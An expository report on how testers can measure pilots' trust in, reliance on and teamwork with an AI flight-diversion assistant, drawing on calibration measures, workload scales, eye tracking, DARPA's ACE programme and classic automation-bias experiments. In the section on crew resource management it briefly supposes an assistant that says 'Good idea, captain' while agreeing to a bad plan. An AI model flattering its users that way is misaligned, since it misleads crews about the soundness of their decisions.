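Well-calibrated users don't necessarily perform better, although developers often assume they do. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined that assumption by relating the calibration of people's trust to their performance on a task with an automated aid. If the captain who always says 80 per cent follows all the advice, 160 choices are right. Suppose the other captain follows the 160 high-confidence recommendations, of which 144 are right, and decides alone in the 40 doubtful cases, getting 30 right. That makes 174 right choices. Both captains have the same average calibration, and the 14 extra right choices come from better resolution. A captain with good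 resolution but poor judgement of airports would gain much less.

Asking pilots whether their trust is well calibrated can't replace these measurements. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relied on people's own judgement of whether their trust matched the AI system's performance, because it didn't measure that performance. It acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. Pilots who accept 55 per cent of wrong advice could sincerely report that their trust is about right, since they don't know which advice was wrong.

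### When some errors cost more than others

The rates so far count every mistake equally, but one wrong recommendation may delay the crew by two minutes and another may lead them into a thunderstorm.

In the example, the assistant reduces the captains' mistakes from 40 to 8 when its advice is right and increases them from 10 to 25 when its advice is wrong. Suppose a mistake does 1 unit of harm in the first group of cases and *w* units in the second. The total harm is then 40 + 10*w* without the assistant and 8 + 25*w* with it, so the assistant reduces the total only if 15*w* is less than 32, or *w* is less than about 2.1. But *w* could well be higher. If old weather data cause most of the assistant's errors, those errors will cluster on days when storms are moving, which is when a bad choice of airport is most dangerous.

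Costs also affect how readily pilots should accept advice. If a pilot who rejects wrong advice then chooses well, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

best *c* = ln[(wrong advice ÷ right advice) × (cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting right advice)] ÷ *d′*

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, the best criterion is ln(40 ÷ 160) ÷ 1.52, or about −0.91. The captains' criterion of −0.89 is almost ideal. Because the advice is usually right, it makes sense for them to lean towards accepting it, even though they accept more than half of the wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best criterion is 0 and the same captains accept advice far too readily, so testers can't tell from *c* alone whether pilots are too trusting.

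Guo and colleagues assign a payoff to each outcome and compare what people achieved with what a perfectly rational decision-maker could have achieved with the same information. We can apply this to the example by giving one point for each right airport and assuming that the captain and the assistant picked the same airport in the ten cases where both were wrong.

| Quantity | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
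| Rational baseline | The better of always following the assistant and never following it | 160 |
| Captains' result | What the captains achieved with the assistant | 167 |
| Benchmark at the captains' reliance level | Switching as often as the captains did, but on the best possible occasions | 181 |
| Rational benchmark | Taking the better choice every time | 190 |

A rational decision-maker could gain at most 30 points over the baseline, and the captains gained 7. Guo and colleagues divide the missing 23 points into two parts. The captains switched to the assistant's choice in 49 of 70 disagreements, although only 40 switches would have been right. Anyone who switched that often would have accepted at least nine wrong recommendations, losing nine points, or 30 per cent of the possible gain. This is the reliance loss. The other 14 points, or 47 per cent, are the discrimination loss, which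 comes from switching in the wrong disagreements.

This split can help a developer decide what to fix. Telling the captains that the assistant is less reliable than they think could reduce the reliance loss. Showing the age of the weather report could reduce the discrimination loss, because it helps the captains see which recommendations to doubt. In this example, the discrimination loss is larger.

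The same method changed the interpretation of a published experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but calculated that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting them, so the experiment could reveal little about whether people and AI can do better together. A diversion trial would have the same problem if the planted errors were so few, or the captains' own choices so poor, that following the assistant every time was nearly the best strategy.

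The benchmark of 190 may be too demanding, because it assumes a captain could have recognised the better choice every time. If nothing in the cockpit showed that the storm had moved, even a rational captain would have gone to Salzburg. Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower estimates of the benchmark for a similar reason. In a cockpit trial, testers could get a more realistic figure by having experienced captains study each problem without time pressure, using only the information the crew had.

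### Repeated decisions by the same pilot

Two hundred decisions by ten captains contain less information than 200 decisions by 200 captains. The 22 wrong recommendations the captains accepted might be spread evenly among the ten, or five captains might have accepted all four of theirs while the other five accepted only two in total. The over-reliance rate is 55 per cent either way. An even spread suggests a problem with the display, while the uneven one suggests that some captains check the recommendations and others don't.

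A rough correction is to divide the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per pilot and *ρ* measures how similar one pilot's decisions are. The 40 decisions with wrong advice include 4 per pilot, so if *ρ* is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 21 independent decisions. Testers should at least publish each pilot's results separately.

Pilots' reliance on advice also changes as they use a system. In *Adjust for Trust*, each person solved 30 problems, learning the right answer and then rating their trust in the AI after each one. Doctors who disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis still accepted it 26 per cent of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected right diagnoses 68 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

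This link between trust and reliance looks stronger than the weak correlations in Patton's collection. One likely reason is that each rating came just before the next decision and reflected recent events, whereas many of the older studies compared general trust between people. The study had only about 20 doctors per condition, so differences between the doctors could account for part of the effect.

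Testers can look for changes in reliance by comparing earlier decisions with later ones. If the captains accepted 7 of the first 20 wrong recommendations and 15 of the last 20, they may have been growing complacent. The reverse pattern would suggest that they were learning where the assistant fails. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, most studies measure each interaction separately, and few examine how reliance develops over time.

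### Advice with no single right answer

Every measure so far requires knowing which advice was right. If Salzburg and Munich are both reasonable choices on a clear day, counting either as an error would only measure whether the captains share the test designer's priorities.

Testers can still measure how much the advice influences the choice. Suppose the assistant recommends Salzburg to ten randomly chosen crews and Munich to ten others. If eight crews in the first group fly to Salzburg and five in the second also do, the recommendation has raised the share choosing Salzburg by 30 percentage points. This figure would be very uncertain with only 20 crews, and it wouldn't show whether the influence was good or bad. But an authority might want to know that an assistant can change so many decisions between two reasonable options.

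Testers could also have a panel of experienced captains decide in advance which airports are acceptable. Testers would then count a crew as over-relying only if it followed the assistant to an airport outside that list. This method doesn't identify the best option, but it focuses on the errors that matter most for safety.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match their own in different ways. It cites earlier work showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. A captain who already prefers Salzburg might skim the assistant's explanation and miss how old the weather report is. Testers could put a false statement in the reasoning behind an acceptable recommendation and see whether the crew notices it.

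Benk and Sokol think the decision-theoretic measures of Guo and colleagues work only when the decision problem is already settled, because the measures require known values for the outcomes and an optimal choice to compare with. This objection is fair when the values are in dispute, but less serious when the conclusion holds over a wide range of values. In the 200-case example, evaluators only need to decide whether a mistake made when the advice is wrong is more or less than about twice as bad as one made when the advice is right.

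They also point out that an AI system can change its users' goals and preferences, which changes the standard for judging its advice. An assistant that shows flying time in large figures at the top of the screen might lead captains to care more about saving time and less about terrain. Testers could ask captains to rank these priorities before and after the trial, then compare any changes with those among captains who used a different display.

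Benk and Sokol would judge a decision partly by its process, including whether the decision-maker framed the problem around the relevant goals and chose a suitable strategy. For a diversion, observers could record whether the crew compared at least two airports, asked for current weather and agreed on what would make them change the plan. A crew that does all this and still picks a poor airport may have been unlucky. Testers have little reason to expect a crew that picks a good airport without taking any of these steps to do so again.

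## Measuring attention, workload and teamwork

A crew can accept every correct recommendation, reject every incorrect one, and still fly less safely than it did without the assistant. The assistant might correctly recommend diverting to Salzburg while the first officer is writing down a clearance, and the first officer might miss half of the clearance as a result. Or both pilots might study the list of airports while nobody monitors the fuel.

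Suppose each pilot would miss a fuel leak 30 times in 100. If their lapses are independent, both pilots miss it 9 times in 100. If the assistant distracts both at the same moments, their lapses coincide and the crew could miss the leak up to 30 times in 100, even though neither pilot misses it more often than before.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who were not pilots worked with an automated pilot on a simulated maritime surveillance mission. When the automated pilot steered around enemy ships by itself, the aircraft suffered less damage and the team performed more predictably, though missions took longer. But when participants had a lot to do, their situation awareness fell as the automated pilot became more complex, which measuring damage alone would not have shown.

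### Workload

Pilots usually fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) just after a scenario. They rate six aspects of the work from 0 to 100, and a higher number always means a heavier load, so a pilot who did well gives a low number for performance. The table shows invented ratings from a captain who flew two equally hard diversions.

| Aspect | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
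| Mental demand | 70 | 45 |
| Physical demand | 15 | 15 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 75 |
| Performance | 30 | 25 |
| Effort | 65 | 45 |
| Frustration | 30 | 35 |
| Average | 45 | 40 |

A developer could report that the assistant reduced workload by 5 points even if time pressure rose by 15, perhaps because the recommendation arrived during a radio call.

In the original scoring method, pilots also compare the six aspects in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the pilot chose it. If this captain ranks time pressure first, followed by frustration, performance, mental demand, effort and physical demand, the weighted score rises from 47.7 to 48.3 with the assistant. Testers should therefore choose the scoring method before the trial and publish all six ratings.

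The Bedford scale is simpler. A pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions: whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers lead to a group of descriptions, from which the pilot picks a rating between 1 and 10. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), test pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford based the scale on an older one for how easily an aircraft handles.

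Most of the ratings describe spare capacity. At 3, the pilot has enough for any desirable extra task, and at 6 the pilot has little left. These ratings suit a trial of the diversion assistant because a busy crew drops extra tasks such as calling Salzburg for the current weather. The numbers are ranks, so averaging them can mislead. A change from 3 to 4 matters more than a change from 4 to 5, because at 4 the pilot no longer considers the workload satisfactory.

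Pilots normally give both kinds of rating afterwards, when two bad minutes may no longer stand out from an easy half-hour. Testers can instead ask about a short, named period, such as the time between the recommendation and the turn. They should also include a flight on which the assistant stops working halfway through the diversion. Kirwan, a researcher at EUROCONTROL, expects AI to bring more quiet periods followed by intense ones, especially if it suddenly fails (*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, 2025). A crew that had let the assistant compare the airports would then have to start the comparison late.

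Some automation takes over tasks according to its own estimate of the operator's workload. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) studied this with 24 Army aviators, who each completed four sessions on a set of computer tasks. The displays either showed or hid the automation's state and reasons, and the aviators either chose when to hand over a task or had the automation activated for them. Comparing all four combinations lets researchers see whether an explanation helps most when the pilot did not ask for the change.

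### Situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what pilots know. Testers freeze the simulator without warning, blank the displays and ask questions whose answers they can check against the simulation. For the Salzburg flight, they might ask:

- How old is the weather report for Salzburg? (perceiving)
- Could you still land at Munich with the required fuel reserve? (understanding)
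- Will the storm reach Salzburg before you do? (anticipating)

The usual score is the share of correct answers, but some answers matter more than others. A captain who answers nine out of ten questions correctly but doesn't know how old the weather report is would score high and could still make a serious mistake.

A question about the weather report can alert the crew, just as a questionnaire before the flight can. Testers can wait to ask it until the crew has committed to an airport, or use separate crews for the freezes and for the planted error. Blanking the displays is also a problem because a pilot who can't remember a figure may know exactly where to find it. Testers can instead leave the displays on and time the answer. They can do this without stopping the flight by having the controller ask a question such as "How long can you hold?"

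SAGAT is less good at showing whether pilots understand why the assistant chose an airport. Kirwan calls this sense-making and says there is no straightforward measure of how easily a crew will make sense of a particular situation. He recommends combining realistic simulations of abnormal events with awareness measures, debriefings, and safety and performance data.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate, many times a second, where a pilot is looking. Testers divide the cockpit into areas, such as the assistant's display, the weather radar, the flight instruments and the window. They can measure how often and for how long the pilot looks at each area, and how often the pilot's eyes move from the assistant's display to an independent source.

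For the diversion, the most useful measure is probably the share of recommendations where someone looked at the radar before the crew accepted them. Total time looking at the radar is less useful because it could be the same for a crew that checked before turning and one that discovered the storm during the descent.

Researchers comparing pilots' gaze need to account for each pilot's role. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a model that identified from eye movements which pilot was flying and which was monitoring, with 97 per cent accuracy. It relied mostly on how often and how long each pilot looked at the tracking task. If the captain flies the aircraft with the assistant and monitors without it, a change in gaze may be due to the change of role rather than to trust.

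Pilots can also look at something without noticing it. Kirwan describes "looking but not seeing", in which people stop giving real attention to cross-checks and contradictory evidence. For example, a captain might look at the storm on the radar while thinking about the passenger. A captain who never looks at the radar, on the other hand, may have heard about the storm from the controller.

### When looking less is reasonable

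Pilots who look less often at the instruments that would reveal an assistant's errors may have become complacent, or they may have learned that the assistant rarely fails. The eye-tracking data could be identical in both cases, so testers need to know how often a pilot should check those instruments.

A simple model gives an idea of this. Let *T* be the time between checks, *k* the cost of the attention used by one check, *λ* the number of failures per minute, and *c* the cost of each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. On average, a failure happens halfway between two checks, so:

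average cost per minute = *k* ÷ *T* + *λcT* ÷ 2

This cost is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*k* ÷ *λc*)

If the system becomes four times as reliable, the best time between checks doubles. Suppose checking every two minutes was right for the old version. A pilot who checks the new version every four minutes and one who checks it every eight are both looking less than before, but the first has adjusted well and the second is complacent.

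The model assumes that every check reveals a failure and that testers can quantify the costs, which they can do only roughly. It also fits a continuously running autopilot better than an assistant that gives one recommendation.

In a trial, testers can vary the assistant's reliability and see whether pilots change where they look. Captains are using their attention well if they check the radar on most flights with an old weather report and on few flights with a fresh one. Checking equally rarely in both cases is a problem, even if they happen to catch the planted error.

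### Heart, skin and brain signals

Several bodily signals change with mental effort or stress. The heart beats faster and more evenly, sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and the pupils widen. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record changes in brain activity. Researchers like these signals because they can record them continuously without asking the pilot any questions.

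None of these measures responds to trust alone. Pupils also react to light, hard manoeuvres raise the heart rate, and jaw or head movements can disturb an EEG. Resting readings differ so much between people that testers need to compare each pilot's readings with that pilot's baseline.

How researchers interpret these signals also depends on what they were looking for. FOCUS, a prototype assistant described by Kirwan, uses breathing, heart rate and skin conductance to detect when a sudden event has startled a pilot. Other researchers have used heart rate and skin conductance as signs of trust. If a captain's pulse jumps when the assistant recommends Salzburg, the reason could be distrust of the advice, worry about the passenger or a flash of lightning outside.

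### DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, sponsored the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which tried to estimate pilots' trust during flight. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the aim as preparing fighter pilots to work alongside increasingly capable drones, with dogfighting as the first test. SoarTech, which develops autonomous systems, won a contract for the work on trust. Its partners included Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory.

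*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes SoarTech's approach, in which AI flies the aircraft during a dogfight while the pilot handles other tasks and can take over at any time. The researchers estimate the pilot's trust from takeovers, attention to the other tasks, heart rate, skin response and eye movements. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*, the first phase produced a model of trust from the pilots' interactions and physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with what the AI could do.

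Taylor makes the comparison using three probabilities: the AI's chance of success, the pilot's own chance, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance. Suppose a pilot would win 70 per cent of dogfights and the AI would win 60 per cent, but the pilot believes the AI would win 80 per cent. That is over-trust, because the pilot lets the AI fly even though it is more likely to lose. If the AI would win 75 per cent, the pilot still overestimates it but is right to let it fly. Sensors can at best help estimate the pilot's belief, so the other two figures have to come from elsewhere.

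SoarTech also tried out displays meant to correct the pilot's trust in a virtual-reality cockpit. Pilots found it useful to see whether the AI classed its position as attacking, defending or neither, although some wanted to see this only when it was defending. An estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds was hard to compute. The AI also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the team had to slow the display down so people could follow it.

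The Iowa laboratory used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, for tests in the air. The University of Iowa's *CATS in a Nutshell* (2020) describes the recording system, which can collect data from sensors on the pilot and in the aircraft and lets researchers follow an experiment from the ground. The L-29 had an F-35 helmet with a head tracker. Head direction shows roughly whether a pilot is watching the other aircraft or the cockpit displays, but it can miss a glance between two nearby displays because pilots can move their eyes without turning their heads.

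*Automating Flight Control* reports that the AI generated control inputs for the L-29, which a safety pilot on board carried out. This is a sensible precaution, but it complicates the measurement, since participants may relax because they know a human has the controls.

### What the flights found

Two studies from the Iowa group report results from live flights. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent in nine dogfight scenarios. The US Air Force Test Pilot School funded the study, so it is closely related to ACE but not simply a product of it. The researchers identified three possible indicators of trust: how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their real-time mental workload. They used trust questionnaires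 to validate them.

Highland and colleagues leave for later work the distinction that matters most for safety, which is whether the measured trust is appropriate trust, over-trust or under-trust. Trust ratings also predict behaviour only weakly, so an indicator could agree well with the questionnaires and still predict poorly which pilots will miss an error.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, describes a study in which pilots did combat-related tasks during real manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. Pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system helped them divide their attention. This is encouraging evidence that a cockpit can help pilots decide where to look, but neither higher trust nor better performance on the combat-related tasks shows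 that they would have caught a mistake in the flying.

Takeovers are easier to interpret than heartbeat data, but they have to be compared with what the AI was doing. A pilot who takes over when a collision is imminent has used the controls well, while one who interrupts a sound manoeuvre may be relying on the AI too little. Few takeovers could mean that the AI flew well, or that it flew badly and the pilot was too busy to notice.

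### Whether the signals separate trust from workload

So far, the ACE work gives little reason to think that bodily signals can distinguish trust from workload or stress. Highland and colleagues use workload as a possible sign of trust. In Smith and Schnell's experiment, trust rose as workload fell, so a sensor that responded only to workload would also have appeared to track trust.

Workload in a dogfight also has causes unrelated to trust. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how workload varies with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on display. For example, a pilot's pulse may rise because an opponent is close behind, even if the pilot fully trusts the AI.

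A better test would vary the AI's reliability and the number of other tasks independently. Suppose pilots' average heart rates, in beats per minute, are as follows.

| | Reliable AI | Unreliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few other tasks | 80 | 82 |
| Many other tasks | 92 | 95 |

The extra tasks add 12 or 13 beats, and the AI's unreliability adds only 2 or 3. Software that treated every rise as distrust would mostly detect workload. Even the 2 or 3 beats might come from the effort of monitoring a less reliable AI. A convincing signal of trust would also have to differ between pilots who do the same tasks with the same AI but trust it to different degrees.

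In the meantime, the signals can help testers find moments to discuss in the debriefing. If both pilots' heart rates jumped when the recommendation appeared, testers can replay the recording and ask what happened. Testers should agree beforehand on who may see the data. Kirwan points out that pilots may worry that such data could raise doubts about their medical fitness, which they need to keep their licences.

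### How the pilots work together

Most teamwork problems leave evidence in what the crew says and does. The table gives examples for a two-pilot trial of the diversion assistant.

| Aspect | What testers can record | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Questions, warnings and replies | The first officer asks about Munich and the captain, reading the display, doesn't reply |
| Shared understanding of the plan | Each pilot's separate account of the plan and what would change it | Both expect to land at Salzburg, but only one has a limit for turning back |
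| Authority | Who chooses the airport and who activates the route | The new route becomes active before the pilots have agreed |
| Recovery from disagreement | The time from an objection to a decision, and whether the crew checked the disputed fact | The captain ends the discussion by pointing to the assistant's ranking |
| Effect on the other pilot | The first officer's checks and objections with and without the assistant | The first officer stops looking at the radar |

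Pilots can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if both believe that Salzburg is clear when it isn't. Testers therefore have to compare the pilots' accounts with the actual situation as well as with each other. Settling a disagreement quickly isn't necessarily a sign of good teamwork either. A crew that argues for a minute and then calls Salzburg has done better than one that decides within five seconds to trust the screen.

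Disagreements may be too rare to study if testers wait for them. A confederate first officer can object to Salzburg at the same point on every flight, so testers can compare how each captain responds with and without the assistant. To find out whether real first officers would speak up, testers could use ordinary crews and give the first officer information the captain doesn't have, such as a message from the cabin crew.

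The comparison with flights without the assistant is especially important for measuring the assistant's effect on the other pilot. A quiet first officer may have lost interest because the assistant seems to be handling everything, or may be quiet on every flight.

### EUROCONTROL's requirements for human-AI teams

Kirwan's requirements are mainly a tool for designers. He developed them in HAIKU, a research project funded by the European Union, after reviewing seven decades of human-factors research. There are 165 in his count (the figures he gives for the individual categories add up to 167), and 51 overlap with EASA's guidance. They cover eight areas:

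- human-centred design
- roles and responsibilities
- sense-making
- communication
- teamworking
- errors and failure management
- competencies and training
- organisational readiness

The design team treats each requirement as a question, answers it "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and justifies the answer. Several questions fit the Salzburg case well. One is whether the cockpit has enough displays that don't depend on AI for pilots to check the situation independently. The weather radar would help meet this requirement. Others are whether the whole crew can see the AI's picture of the situation and whether pilots have met wrong advice in simulator training.

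Only 11 of the requirements are about teamworking. Kirwan thinks this may be the area that most urgently needs research, and says its requirements rest largely on existing knowledge and practice.

He applied the set to three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, usually spending a full day with each design team. FOCUS directs a startled single pilot's attention to the right instrument. COMBI, much like the Salzburg assistant, helps a two-pilot crew choose a new airport, but it offers up to three options and lets the crew change its priorities. ISA suggests to airport tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use a runway.

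The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues. Some led to changes, such as making it clearer whether the system was on, and others led to further tests, including measures of workload. The team also had to consider whether the assistant's highlighting could interfere with other alerts in an emergency. Counting correct decisions would not reveal problems like these. The design teams considered the process worthwhile, although they belonged to the same project that produced the requirements.

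The answers are weaker as evidence that a system is safe. The reviewers clearly agreed that the workload with COMBI lets the crew stay ahead of events, because COMBI would save at least ten minutes of work. That is a good argument, but it isn't a measurement of workload in the busiest minute. They also answered yes for FOCUS because the period is short, even though its pilot is only reacting to events.

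The reviewers reported that the pilots and controllers did not over-trust the systems because they knew the systems were prototypes. Nobody had taught them to recognise bad output. Pilots using an approved product would not have this reason for caution, so over-trust needs to be reassessed at each stage of development.

### Whether crew resource management ratings carry over

Airlines already assess how well pilots work together. Crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews in leadership, decision-making and communication, grew out of accidents in the late 1970s, including the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife. Instructors rate a crew's observable behaviour in a simulator. NOTECHS, a European rating system, groups this behaviour into cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision-making.

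Only some ideas about human teamwork apply when rating the assistant as a third crew member. Kirwan discusses a well-known theory of teamwork with five components: leadership, monitoring each other's performance, backing each other up, adaptability, and team orientation, which roughly means putting the team's goals first. According to the theory, teams also need shared mental models, mutual trust and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms a message and the sender checks the confirmation.

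Closed-loop communication carries over best, because testers can see whether the assistant confirms the crew's change of priorities and whether the crew notices a wrong confirmation. Backing up also has a reasonable equivalent, such as the assistant warning the crew that they have forgotten to consider runway length. Monitoring is more doubtful, since the assistant may check the captain's choice against the same outdated weather report that made its own advice wrong.

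Team orientation and mutual trust barely apply to an AI assistant, which has no interests to set aside and doesn't trust the captain in return. Instructors rating these qualities would probably be rating the assistant's manner. An assistant that says "Good idea, captain" might score well on cooperation while agreeing to a bad plan. Kirwan concludes from early studies that aviation doesn't need AI that resembles a person or mimics emotion. In one of those studies, pretending that an AI teammate was human didn't improve overall performance, and people accepted fewer of its solutions.

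CRM ratings are more useful when instructors rate only the two pilots, on flights with and without the assistant. If cooperation ratings fall with the assistant, the developer has a reason to examine how the crew divides its attention. The instructors will usually know which flights had the assistant, so at least two should rate each recording independently. They could also miss a new kind of problem, where two pilots earn high marks for talking clearly and politely about the assistant's display while neither looks at anything else.

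Defense Acquisition Magazine proposes a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for assessing the AI itself without treating it as a colleague. Yes-or-no questions about whether the pilot had to intervene and whether the flight could continue safely lead to a rating of normal, abnormal or emergency. The evaluator then records whether the pilot could use an existing procedure or had to improvise. This would distinguish a crew that rejected Salzburg early with an ordinary call to the controller from one that had to improvise an escape among the mountains. But the scale depends on somebody intervening or recognising that they should have. An evaluator might still give a rating of normal if a crew followed the assistant into the edge of the storm and landed safely by luck.

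## Experiments in which the automation was wrong

Most of the classic evidence on how people respond to faulty automation comes from experiments published between 1992 and 2006. The automation included monitoring routines, a route calculator and an early neural network, all simple by current standards. The experiments are still useful evidence about the people using current AI systems, because the researchers chose when the automation would fail and could compare what people did under different conditions. They can't show how often a current system will be wrong.

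### Monitoring automation that seldom changes

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people took part in two experiments on a PC-based flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored a set of gauges. When a pointer drifted from its normal position, the software usually detected and corrected the fault. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

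*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this design in detail for 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. One group had software of constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and 9 for the other half. For the other group, the software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed, but also to focus on the other two tasks.

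The groups did not differ clearly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group with varying reliability caught more of the faults the software missed, and its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block. The constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off, so people had to find all 16 faults themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

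The researchers' explanation is that people quickly form a fixed view of a system that always behaves the same way. The effect also depended on people having other tasks to do. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected faults very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant.

It is harder to say whether the constant-reliability group was complacent in the strict sense of checking less than the software's reliability warranted. The best evidence in the experiment that they were is that people whose software missed seven faults in each block did no better than people whose software missed two. Those with the worse software should have watched the gauges more closely if they were dividing their attention sensibly. But each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

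Participants also had some reason to check the gauges less often. A missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so missing one had little consequence in the simulation. They could also use their attention elsewhere. In a companion experiment, people tracked the target better when software took over one of their other tasks. Nobody had told participants how many missed faults were worth a given improvement in tracking, so there is no agreed standard for how often they should have looked at the gauges. I think the experiment establishes that steady performance by the automation makes people worse at catching its failures when they are busy, but not how unreasonable the participants were.

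The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes, with software that missed at least 12 faults an hour. If the diversion assistant wrongly recommends Salzburg five minutes into the first session of a certification trial, the crew will not have had time to get used to it. The crew also needs to do its ordinary work during the trial, because if pilots only have to judge the recommendation, the trial resembles the condition in which people monitored very well.

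Reliability can also decline without any obvious failure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* found that people could notice smaller declines the longer they monitored an aid. In the middle and later parts of the session, however, the decline had to be larger for them to notice it if the aid had started at 90 per cent reliability. Testers could let the diversion assistant's weather data become gradually older over several flights instead of introducing one very old report.

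### Unannounced events and a false engine-fire warning

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays and extensive automation. In some events the automation failed to report a problem, which could lead to an omission error. In another, it gave a false engine-fire warning, which could lead to a commission error. The pilots made both kinds of error.

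A pilot who receives a fire warning has good reason to act quickly, because ignoring a real fire could be much worse than shutting down a healthy engine. Following a false warning may therefore reflect a reasonable view of the risks as well as too much faith in the automation. The first explanation doesn't apply to the unannounced events, in which no alert gave the pilot a reason to hurry.

A trial of the diversion assistant needs both missed warnings and false alarms. The assistant could give no warning of the storm at Salzburg on one flight and urgently report a nonexistent storm over Munich on another. Before concluding that crews who follow the false alert were biased, testers should find out whether those crews had time to look at the radar.

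Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" cues that hadn't been present. A pilot who expects a fire to come with certain instrument readings may sincerely report having seen those readings when they never appeared. In the Salzburg case, a captain might say that the radar looked clear when nobody had looked at it. Testers therefore have to compare debriefing answers with the cockpit recording, even if they have no reason to doubt the pilot's honesty.

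Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports a related experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who relied only on their instruments had a much higher response rate. The magazine considered this a reason for alarm about modern cockpits in general, but an experiment with students in a basic simulator is weak support for that conclusion.

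### Flight-planning advice

The old experiment closest to the diversion assistant is reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, decided how to route an aircraft around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning system to solve the same four problems in the same order. Every version showed the weather and calculated time and fuel for a route the pilot drew. One version could also find a route on request, within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. A third did all this and automatically suggested a route at the start.

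The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms spread over a large area. A western route was better, but the system treated the weather forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown together.

| Version | Flew the system's route in problem 1, where it was reasonable | Flew the poor eastern route in problem 3 | Worked out routes in more than one direction in problem 3 |
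|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws routes | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| System finds routes on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| System suggests a route automatically | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out alternatives, more than in either other group. Several of them drew the western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the eastern route without examining it as critically. At least one said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

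All 30 pilots displayed the radar picture in this problem, but eight still chose the poor route. Some were looking at the forecast when they should have been looking at the current weather. If a trial had counted looking at the radar as a successful check, all 30 would have passed.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The four pilots over-relied in the sense used here, because they followed wrong advice, but the word doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The first problem gives a better idea of how the system affected pilots' thinking. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg on a magnified map, where they could see how close the shorter route came to the storm. Six of the ten kept farther away. Most of the pilots who were given a complete route saw it on a map of the whole country, thought it looked fine and accepted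 it.

The researchers had not predicted this effect in the first problem. They admit that they overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, much as their pilots did. Designers of a certification trial could make the same mistake, so an independent pilot should also look for problems in the "good" scenarios.

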